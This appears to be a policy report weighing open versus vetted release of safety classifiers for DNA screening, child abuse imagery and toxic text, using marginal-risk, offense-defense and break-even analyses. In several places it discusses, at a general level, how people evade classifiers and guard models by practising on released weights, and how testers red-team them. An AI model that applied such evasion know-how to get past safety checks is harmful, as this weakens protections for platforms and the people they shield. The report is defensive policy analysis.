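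Two free systems take opposite approaches to the list of hazards. One is the Common Mechanism, an open-source program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation. According to IBBIS's *commec* page, a setup command downloads the databases the program needs. Its false-positive rate was below 2% in tests by IBBIS, as summarised by Longterm Wiki.

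SecureDNA, a screening system from a Swiss foundation, conceals its list of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A program at the DNA company cuts an order into short pieces. With the help of several key servers, it turns each piece into a code that nobody can reverse without the secret key, and no single server holds the whole key. A database compares the codes with those of known hazards and reports whether any match. Because both the order and the hazards are in code, the database's operator can't read either.

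| | Common Mechanism | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Open source | Source code public, except some monitoring code |
| Hazard list | Anyone can download the databases | Coded, so DNA companies and server operators can't read it |
| Where the check happens | On the user's own computer | Partly on shared servers that see only codes |
| How outsiders can check coverage | By examining the databases | By submitting sequences, within limits |
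| What happens to a newly found hazard | Adding it to the databases makes it public | Scientists can add it without announcing it |

Baum and colleagues say a main reason for secrecy is that scientists regularly find new biological threats, and a public list would reveal which ones specialists take seriously. They write that "by design, no one" knows the full list. Laboratories with permission to work on a listed hazard can get an exemption token, a digital certificate that lets their order through.

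SecureDNA could still be usefully tested despite the concealment. The team screened more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces of DNA. SecureDNA denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. But the test measured false alarms on ordinary orders, not how many hazards the system would miss. Outsiders can study missed hazards much more easily with the Common Mechanism.

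In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) used SecureDNA's public code to work out how the parts of the system identify one another. They found a weakness that could undermine the limits on queries, which help keep the hazard list secret. They told SecureDNA's team, and a later version of the software adopted their fix. Supporters of openness expect this kind of benefit, although the fault was in ordinary software, not a neural network.

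The two teams disagreed about how important it is to keep the list secret. SecureDNA's developers said secrecy wasn't very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that it matters mainly for the few new ones. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret. If SecureDNA's developers are right, the two approaches can be combined, with the Common Mechanism covering hazards that are already public and a concealed list adding those that aren't.

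### Giving data to approved researchers

Research on screening also produces sensitive material. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether screening software could detect hazardous proteins designed by AI, and helped improve the software. Other researchers needed the data and code to check and extend the work, but publishing everything could have helped people evade screening.

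The team therefore placed the sensitive material with IBBIS, which gives access in tiers based on hazard, from summaries up to sensitive data and working software. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS can loosen the restrictions if the material stops being dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

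This arrangement, similar to one the toxicity researchers Urbina and colleagues proposed for models like theirs, lets experts examine the evidence without making it public. It also gives the committee a lot of power. A capable scientist without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval, and readers without access have to trust those who have it.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose access tiers for AI tools as well as data. They argue that controlling access reduces misuse and makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. Their main concern is software that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. A classifier that only recognises plainly worded requests would need much weaker controls, even if the data used to test it needed strict ones.

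Wintermute and colleagues have published two of the biology benchmark's 107 tasks and restrict access to the full set. LatchBio could still run 73 of the tasks on six guard models that anyone can download, so a developer can release a model openly and have it tested on threats that the public never sees.

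## Child abuse imagery and vetted access

A researcher who doubts a hate speech classifier can collect hateful comments and test it, but collecting images to test a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is usually a crime. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, possessing these images is illegal in most of the world, and the children in them suffer again each time someone looks.

Outsiders can't lawfully collect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which removes much of the benefit that open weights offer with other classifiers. They could run a published CSAM classifier and measure its false alarms on lawful pictures, such as family holidays or medical photographs. But they couldn't measure its recall, retrain it where it was weak, or build their own, because all three require confirmed abuse images.

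The law is less of an obstacle to offenders, who already break it. With a private copy of a classifier, they could practise evading detection, search for abusive images or try to steer an image generator. ROOST describes a wave of AI-generated abuse material, so offenders evidently don't need a classifier to produce it. Nobody knows how much a classifier would add, and hardly anyone could lawfully run an experiment to find out.

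Organisations in the field have stated some of the reasons for restricting access. Thorn, the child-safety organisation, says on its product page, Thorn's *CSAM Detection from Experts in Child Safety Technology*, that building an effective detector takes expertise and access to sensitive data. Other reasons are inferences from the behaviour of other classifiers:

| Reason for restricting access | Basis |
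|---|---|
| Possessing the images is a crime in most countries | Stated by Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Building a detector takes sensitive data | Stated by Thorn |
| Users must be able to review and report what they find | Stated by ROOST, citing "the sensitivity of the material involved" |
| Offenders could test images on a private copy | Inferred from research on evasion |
| Offenders could search or steer a generator with the scores | Inferred from experiments with other classifiers |
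| The weights could reveal something about the training images | Inferred from the landscapes that Goh drew out of Yahoo's pornography detector |

The case against open release is weaker for text classifiers. *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, a downloadable classifier from the developer urtho, flags requests for an image generator to make abuse material, so that a service can stop them before the generator creates anything. A developer can train such a model without holding any abusive images, and most readers would recognise a plain request anyway. But some text is sensitive too. According to Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* (2020), platforms must apply for its free list of more than 37,000 keywords, presumably because a public list would help people find the material.

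### OpenAI's release of 16 November 2026

OpenAI's new classifier estimates how likely an image is to show CSAM and indicates whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other broadly available classifier has a specific signal for AI-generated CSAM, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This signal can help staff decide what to review first, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The distinction can be urgent because a photograph may show a child whom investigators could still find and protect. OpenAI's model card (2026) describes additional "internal signals" for severe subcategories.

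The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped design, train and test the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that this partnership let OpenAI use access-controlled data from past cases. A small company or university group couldn't substitute more computing power for such a partnership.

OpenAI requires applicants to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and ROOST says other free tools for finding new abuse material come with the same condition. An approved platform sends an image to OpenAI's servers and gets scores back. If a score passes the platform's threshold, a trained reviewer looks at the image and decides whether to report it.

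Many small platforms have no software for the last two steps, review and reporting. ROOST offers Coop, a free program that an organisation runs on its own machines, and OpenAI connected the classifier to it at launch. Coop already worked with hash matching and with Google's classifier. Platforms still have to supply their own reviewers, but Coop queues flagged images for them, records their decisions, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that handles both review and reporting.

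The review condition also protects people whose lawful pictures the classifier flags. AiSeek reports that, according to OpenAI, a score can't establish that an image is abusive and someone with expertise has to look at it. Without that review, a platform could report a parent to the authorities for a picture of their child in the bath. OpenAI can require human review as a condition of access and cut off a platform that ignores it, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

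### What the tests measured

OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse.

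Fewer false flags mean less work for reviewers, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that viewing large amounts of this material can damage investigators' mental health. But the comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. Other platforms may also get different results, since their users upload different pictures.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Their results, which Newsroom America reports, are hard to compare because each company measured something different:

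| Who tested it | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to serious action |
| SafetyKit, which sells content-review software | The classifier found 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

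Some of the remaining 28% of fal's flags could have been known abuse images rather than mistakes. Invideo AI's figure depends on its rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit's result is encouraging for drawings, but without a false-positive rate it doesn't show how many harmless cartoons reviewers would have to look at.

The most troubling result in the model card is that the main signal missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 9.7% to 15.5% for the other reported groups. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a rough guide to whatever visual differences affect the model.

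A platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold, though this sends more lawful pictures to reviewers. It can also give more weight to other evidence, such as users' complaints. Neither measure fixes the classifier itself. According to the model card, the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

### What published measurements can replace

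Researchers found Perspective API's biases by sending it sentences and comparing the scores. Outsiders couldn't have found the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier that way, even with the weights, because testing it requires abuse images. OpenAI had lawful access to the necessary data through NCMEC and published results that outsiders couldn't have obtained themselves. A good model card can therefore be more useful than open weights for assessing recall on abuse images.

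A model card still has limits, because OpenAI chose and ran the tests itself, and readers can't repeat them or try kinds of images it left out. Open weights would let outsiders check for false alarms on lawful pictures, such as those of children at a swimming pool, without asking permission. They would also give outsiders a fixed copy for later comparison. A model card describes one version, so OpenAI would have to publish new measurements whenever it changed the model.

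Vetted access fills only part of this gap. An approved platform can estimate precision on its own traffic by counting how many flags its reviewers confirm. It can't estimate recall by submitting confirmed abuse images, because OpenAI tells users in its developer documentation never to submit known CSAM. The platform therefore depends on someone else to measure what the classifier misses.

An independent body with lawful access to the images could benchmark classifiers without publishing the images or the weights. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its model card, and ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Such a benchmark would need images from more than one source. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a classifier trained on the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database to perform quite differently from one trained on American data.

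Other developers have little incentive to follow OpenAI's example. Anyone who publishes error rates invites criticism and perhaps legal liability, while a competitor with worse results can keep quiet. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". Its Coop software puts some pressure on developers by showing a model card for every connected classifier, even if all the fields are empty.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness, but their praise isn't entirely independent, because one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which helped launch the classifier. The racial gap, however, is an unflattering result that OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

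### Open fingerprinting code and closed lists

Tools that look for known images are much easier to release openly. Meta has published the code for PDQ, which computes a fingerprint that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A platform can run PDQ on its own machines, but it also needs a list of fingerprints from verified abuse images. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, directs developers to NCMEC for such lists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, offers a matching service to eligible small businesses.

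PDQ's code contains nothing learned from abuse images. The sensitive information is in the lists, which the child-protection organisations control and can update without changing the code. SecureDNA's system for screening DNA orders similarly combines mostly public code with a concealed list of hazards. A developer can't divide a classifier this way, because its weights contain whatever it has learned from the abuse images.

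Some fingerprinting code is restricted. Microsoft's PhotoDNA does much the same job as PDQ, and eligible companies can get a sublicence through the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety. Restricting the code may make it harder for offenders to study its weaknesses, but it also means small platforms have another application to complete.

| Tool | What it finds | How a platform gets it | Where the check runs |
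|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Possible new abuse images | Free, after approval | OpenAI's servers |
| Google's Content Safety API | Possible new abuse images and videos | After approval | Google's servers |
| Thorn's Safer | Known and possible new images and videos, and signs of exploitation in text | As a customer of Thorn | The customer's own systems, or through a service |
| Meta's PDQ | Copies of known images | By downloading the code | The platform's own machines |

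Google's service ranks images and videos for human review, giving higher priority to those more likely to show abuse. Thorn sells a tool that matches known material and a classifier that detects new material, both separately and as a combined product. It suggests that AI companies use the classifier on their training data, user uploads and model outputs.

PDQ finds only known images, so it can't replace any of the three classifiers. Its openness is therefore a poor argument for publishing the classifiers' weights, but it shows that some tools can be open to everyone even in a field this sensitive.

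### What vetting costs

The platforms most likely to fail OpenAI's conditions are those with the fewest resources. ROOST says a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Coop can give a volunteer-run forum the software it needs for approval, but not a person who is trained and willing to look at the images. With open weights, the forum could reject every high-scoring upload without anyone seeing it. That would keep some abuse imagery off the site, but nobody would report it, and the forum would also reject some harmless pictures without explanation.

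Independent researchers may also have trouble qualifying, because they have no platform to protect and no reporting team. They also have to apply to the company whose product they want to examine. IBBIS, by contrast, has a committee of experts review requests for sensitive biological data. A similar committee for CSAM classifiers would make it harder for a developer to turn away a critic, although its members would still need to judge who was trustworthy. OpenAI has involved the Tech Coalition and ROOST in sharing access, which may help small platforms apply but doesn't by itself give rejected researchers a way to appeal.

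A platform that gets approval then depends on the provider. Google's Perspective API is about to close after nine years, and OpenAI could likewise change its terms or end the service. A smaller problem is that scores can shift when the model changes. OpenAI warns users of its general moderation service that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds after upgrades. The CSAM classifier's name in the service ends in "latest", which suggests that it may also change while platforms are using it. Numbered versions would solve most of the problem of shifting scores, as they would have for Perspective.

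Large companies depend on providers too. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier, as well as its library of hashes, or digital fingerprints, to find known images. OpenAI could afford to build its own classifier, but a small platform is more likely to guard against losing a provider by using several. Coop makes that easier. A platform that combines hash matching with Google's and OpenAI's classifiers would still have some protection if one of these services shut down.

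Privacy is harder to protect, because a hosted classifier has to receive the images it checks. If one upload in 100,000 is abusive, a platform that has every upload checked sends the provider 99,999 other images for each abusive one, including private photographs of innocent people. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the hosted classifier Hive made with Thorn converts each image into a list of numbers and permanently deletes the original before making a judgement. This limits what a later breach could expose, but users still have to trust Hive with the original image.

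Another weakness is that someone who stole an approved platform's login could query the classifier until OpenAI noticed. But the thief would be sending illegal images to a company that can log the requests and close the account, and OpenAI says its child safety team reports all instances of CSAM. If it does the same for images sent to the classifier, using a stolen account to learn how to avoid detection would be very risky, while an offender could test images on a downloaded model without that risk.

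### Running the classifier without publishing it

Some of these drawbacks come from hosting, and a developer can avoid them by letting approved users run the classifier themselves. Thorn offers Safer both as a service and in a self-hosted version, in which customers share only limited data with Thorn. Self-hosting suits a messaging or photo-storage company whose users would object to a third party receiving their pictures. Thorn lists Vimeo, Slack and Bluesky among the companies that trust its products.

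Self-hosting could also make a platform less dependent on the provider, if the contract lets it stay on a particular version and use it for some time after support ends. Self-hosting doesn't help an organisation that fails the vetting, and it may be too expensive for one that passes but has no suitable hardware or technical staff.

The main disadvantage of self-hosting is that the provider loses some control over the model. OpenAI can cancel a stolen login, but a developer can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, and every approved organisation that holds a copy could leak it. If each of 200 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking its copy over several years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. With 10 organisations, it would be about 10%. So self-hosting makes most sense for a few organisations with strong security and especially private images,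 while smaller platforms use the hosted service.

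## How to weigh benefit against misuse

The law removes much of the benefit of publishing a CSAM classifier. Releasing most other classifiers brings real benefits and risks, and researchers and governments have proposed several ways to weigh them. They designed nearly all of these methods for large general-purpose models, so some changes are needed before applying them to classifiers.

### Marginal risk, step by step

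Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with the tools available to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They take one kind of misuse at a time, because a model can add a lot to one and nothing to another. Suppose a developer wants to publish an English toxicity classifier and is worried about evasion:

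| Step | What it asks | Answer for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | People who harass others and want their posts to stay up. Few have technical skill, but many could use a finished tool |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens already? | A lot, since harassers can misspell words and repost until something gets through |
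| 3. Existing defences | What limits it now? | Platforms' own classifiers, users' complaints, moderators and account bans |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What does the release add? | Evasion that works far better against the released model than against different ones, judging by Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests |
| 5. Ease of new defences | How well could people adapt? | Platforms can run a different model or retrain on altered text, though small ones may do neither |
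| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | A free, easy program that disguises insults |

Given these answers, the marginal risk is small for a platform that runs a different model and considerable for one that runs the released model unchanged. The answers would differ for other misuses. For writing insults, Step 4 would show almost no marginal risk, because any open language model can write them without a classifier. For censorship, the comparison is with general open-weight models, which can already be used to censor but raise more false alarms.

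In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, where defenders use the same tools, but a lot to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

Kapoor and colleagues were thinking of models that generate content. Releasing one gives people a new ability, and existing defences limit the damage. A classifier may be one of those defences, so releasing it can increase harm by weakening that defence, without giving anyone a new way to cause harm. The developer of a classifier therefore has to answer step 3 twice, once for the current defences and once for the defences as they would be after release.

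The framework can't settle a release decision on its own, as Kapoor and colleagues say. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, it leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### The choice of baseline

A marginal risk can look large or small depending on the comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. gpt-oss-safeguard adds little for anyone compared with gpt-oss, the public model it came from, but it adds a great deal for both moderators and censors compared with a world without free language models.

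Developers who compare each release only with the last one can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each of 15 releases made evasion 5% easier than the last, no single release would look alarming, but evasion would end up about twice as easy. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of this "boiling frog" effect among companies that allow themselves to weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects such comparisons for open weights in particular, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that organisations don't share a baseline.

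Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Equal percentage rises in missed insults and missed weapons requests can likewise hide very different amounts of harm.

A developer should measure the benefits and risks of release against the same baseline. If it dismisses the risk because free general models already exist, it can't fairly take full credit for moderation that those models could also do.

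### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain if they couldn't have got the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. Defenders gain under the same conditions, but they also need a good solution that reaches everyone at risk. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the publication but not to get the knowledge without it.

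Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to favour defenders less often in AI. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

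A released classifier is more useful to defenders than most of the research the paper discusses, because it is a working defence rather than information that might lead to one. The Goldilocks zone covers those who can use a released classifier but couldn't build one. It includes a volunteer-run forum with someone who can install software, but not a large platform that could build its own classifier. Among potential misusers, it includes people who can run a program on downloaded weights but couldn't train a comparable model.

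Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how easily attackers can use defensive knowledge, such as by learning to avoid a detection system. They cite Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When a detector removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available. The same reason applies equally to a hosted detector that anyone can query without limit.

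Their framework covers only security, so the other benefits of publishing have to be weighed separately. Anyone applying it also needs to decide carefully who the attacker is. If a government uses a released classifier to find criticism, the government is the attacker. Its critics can use their own copy to practise getting messages past the classifier, so in this case easy evasion is an argument for release.

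Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier work has already revealed most of it. In the most demanding part of their proposal, Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which makes a release look harmless if similar models are already public. The rule seems too strict for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, because holding back a near-copy would protect nobody. It makes more sense for a kind of classifier that nobody has released yet, because every developer could otherwise justify a release by saying that another developer will soon release one anyway.

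### Rules for groups of models

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of large models with openly available weights. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024. It applied the idea of marginal risk to benefits as well. A risk or benefit counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology, and additional to what models already in circulation had brought.

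NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights now or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, but warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after a dangerous model was public. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

NTIA's study left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, such as CoPE and OpenCC's classifier, so it would have missed most of the classifiers that platforms use. NTIA admitted that the size limit was a weakness, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Size is also a poor guide to the risk a classifier poses.

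Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of access. Most models would remain open. A model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, or into a "sandbox" where people can work with it but can't copy the weights. They write that a developer who can't release a model safely shouldn't release it at all.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones in much the same way. Its authors work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and at the Chinese developer Z.AI. In their view, a developer should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced team could get out of it through further training, since the published version is only a starting point. They also want lower danger thresholds for open models than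 for closed ones, because the developer can't step in after release.

Both schemes rank models mainly by capability, which can put classifiers in the wrong order. A small network trained on images of child abuse belongs in a stricter tier than the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard. A better ranking would start with what the training data contain and whether the scores give users knowledge they lack. Tiers are still useful for classifiers because a developer can put the weights, the training data and any list of hazards in different tiers.

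### A break-even calculation

None of these frameworks sets a threshold for how much benefit justifies a given loss, but a simple calculation can help. Suppose small sites receive 200,000 harmful posts a year and have no automatic detection. A developer releases a classifier that catches 70% of harmful posts, and the sites that adopt it receive half of the 200,000. Those sites then catch 70,000 posts a year that they would have missed.

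Now imagine a large platform that receives 1,000,000 harmful posts a year, where the release makes evasion easier. Each percentage point of recall that the platform loses means another 10,000 missed posts. The release is therefore a net loss if it lowers the platform's recall by more than 7 points. In general, if *S* is the number of harmful posts on small sites, *a* the share that adopters receive, *r* the released model's recall and *L* the number of harmful posts on the large platform, then

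break-even loss of recall = *a* × *r* × *S* / *L*

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Net gain on small sites | Loss of recall that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 posts | 7 points |
| Adopters receive a tenth of the posts, not half | 14,000 posts | 1.4 points |
| Adopters already ran a free general model that caught 60% | 10,000 posts | 1 point |
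| Ten false alarms count as one missed post | 50,200 posts | 5 points |

The last row assumes that 1% of posts on the small sites are harmful and that the classifier flags 2% of harmless ones.

Whether a 7-point loss is likely depends on which model the large platform runs. Suppose the platform normally catches 80% of harmful posts, and some of the people who post them start using the released weights to practise disguising their text. Based on Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results, such a disguise might get past the released model about 80% of the time and a different model about 15%. The disguise would also work on the small sites, which reduces the gain there.

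If the large platform runs the released model, the release becomes a net loss once about 10% of harmful posts carry such a disguise. If the platform runs a different model, the threshold is about 40%. For a lightly retrained copy of the released model, it would probably fall between the two. Most people who post insults won't study a classifier, so 40% seems very unlikely, but 10% is conceivable if someone turns the method into a free app.

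The calculation treats every post as equally harmful, and it subtracts losses to one group, users of the large platform, from gains to another, users of small forums. The company that owns the large platform would suffer the loss and get none of the gain, so it has a reason to keep its classifier private even when release would do more good than harm overall.

### When a disaster is possible

Counting posts works only when the harms are of roughly similar size. Suppose misuse of a released classifier could lead to a disaster as bad as a billion ordinary harmful posts. The gain of 70,000 posts a year is 0.007% of that, so the release does more harm than good if it raises the yearly probability of the disaster by more than 0.007 percentage points, or about 1 in 14,000.

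Researchers can't measure a probability that small, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 14,000 would take a record of about 43,000 years of comparable releases without a disaster. They have to estimate it some other way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes breaking a scenario into steps, estimating each one without AI from historical frequencies, past cases and experts' advice, and then estimating what AI adds. History can help with questions such as how often people have tried to make weapons, but not much with what a released classifier would change, because there is hardly any history of that.

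Small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose a disaster requires four things: someone who wants to cause one gets the classifier, they have a capable generator, the scores lead them to something they would otherwise have missed, and they manage to make and use it. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000, which is above the break-even point. If one of the four has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability falls to 1 in 100,000, which is well below it. Careful experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about any of the four.

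A method this sensitive could also forbid almost anything. A critic could say that a sentiment model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a dictator win a war, and nobody could prove otherwise. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to outweigh the loss. Guesses about tiny probabilities can also favor release. Without a free classifier, a small company's chatbot might answer the one person who is serious about building a weapon. If withholding the classifier therefore adds 0.007% to the probability of a disaster, the two risks cancel out.

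One sensible response is to count a tiny probability only when somebody can describe how the disaster would happen and which step the release would make easier. The claim about the sentiment model fails this test. A claim about OpenCC's classifier would very nearly fail too, because the classifier detects plainly worded requests that its users could recognise themselves. A classifier that could detect whether an unfamiliar genetic sequence was dangerous would be different, because most attackers can't judge that themselves. The test's drawback is that it gives no weight to dangers that nobody has imagined.

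### What nobody can undo

Releasing a classifier by mistake is worse when the release can't be undone, and published weights can't be recalled. NTIA points to Mistral, a French developer that published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer who withholds a classifier can still release it later, so waiting has some value if the developer will learn more by then.

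The earlier example can show how much a trial might be worth. Suppose the release will lower the large platform's recall by either 3 points or 15, with equal probability. Release gains 40,000 posts a year overall in the first case and loses 80,000 in the second. That is an average loss of 20,000, so a developer who had to decide today should not release the classifier. If a trial could reveal which case was true, the developer could release the classifier only in the first case, for an average gain of 20,000 posts a year. But a trial delays release, and if the first case turns out to be true, a six-month trial would forfeit a net gain of 20,000 posts.

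Staged release is meant to get this benefit by widening access gradually. The developer of a classifier could publish a model card, then offer limited queries, then give copies to approved platforms, and publish the weights last. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did something similar with its general-purpose model GLM-5.3. Approved security partners tested it first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI staff helped write this account, so it isn't an independent assessment of how well the stages worked.

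A developer learns about evasion from a trial only if someone in it tries to evade the classifier. Approved platforms will report false alarms and software faults, but the people who would attack the classifier aren't in the trial. The developer would have to pay testers to attack it, as Anthropic did with its guard models.

Other people can also make the delay pointless by building their own version. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news, and then released the model in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in publishing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several.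 A toxicity classifier trained on public comments would be just as easy to copy. Delay would achieve more for a classifier whose training data few people can get.

Closed models have the opposite problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* lists a provider's ability to withdraw a closed model very quickly as an advantage. It is an advantage when a model turns out to be dangerous, but people who rely on a classifier for protection can lose it just as quickly. If the small sites in the example had used a hosted classifier and the host closed it, they would go back to missing 70,000 harmful posts a year. Perspective API's users now face the same problem. A developer can reduce this risk by promising long notice, or by arranging for another organisation to take over, as IBBIS has done for its sensitive biological data.

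### The factors side by side

Different factors decide the matter for different classifiers:

| Type of classifier | What small users gain from open weights | What misuse gains over free tools | Can outsiders test it? | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in text | A cheap filter that they can retrain on local speech | Easier evasion where platforms run the same model | Yes | Many more missed threats and insults |
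| Policy-following | A filter for their own rules | More precise censorship and monitoring | Yes | Covert surveillance of many people |
| Adult sexual imagery | A cheap filter, though they already have free ones | Little, since similar models are public | Yes, within limits on privacy and consent | More images that people never agreed to share |
| Plainly worded weapons requests | A first-stage filter for a chatbot | Little, since most readers recognise such requests | Mostly, with invented prompts | A missed request on a platform that relied on it |
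| Expert-level biology or chemistry | Protection that they couldn't build | Possibly the judgement that an attacker lacks | Only with restricted data | Mass deaths |
| Child abuse images | Checks that keep users' pictures on the site's own machines | A private way to test and search for images | Only for false alarms | More abuse that nobody detects |

The break-even calculation is most useful for toxicity and adult imagery, where each mistake does limited harm and people can correct course later. For an expert-level hazard classifier, the last column outweighs the others, even though nobody can estimate it reliably. Policy-following classifiers are the hardest to judge, because their ability to apply whatever policy they are given helps censors as well as small forums.

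### Who should decide

At present the developer usually decides whether to release a model. It knows the model best and can act fastest, but it also has commercial interests and doesn't bear most of the harm. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that developers release open models on their own judgement, without shared standards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without reporting comparable tests.

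Leaving the decision to each developer also favours release, because the most optimistic developer can publish even if all the others decline. Suppose five developers have similar classifiers that none of them should publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

A funder can step in earlier, before anyone has built the classifier, by making a grant conditional on open release, or on an outside review if the training data are sensitive. This works for universities and non-profits but not for companies that pay for their own research, and the funder may have little influence once it has paid out the grant.

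Conferences can ask researchers to complete a checklist before accepting a paper. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a completed one, with an item on whether the paper describes safeguards for any models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as rules for users, restricted access or safety filters. Researchers answer for themselves, and the guidelines call for only a "best faith effort". The item's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but not detectors, so the developer of a classifier could easily decide that it doesn't apply. The weights may also be online before reviewers read the answer.

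Only a regulator can bind unwilling developers, at least in its own country. The United States has so far been reluctant to bind developers of open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that a new voluntary government review of advanced models would exempt US companies' open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption.

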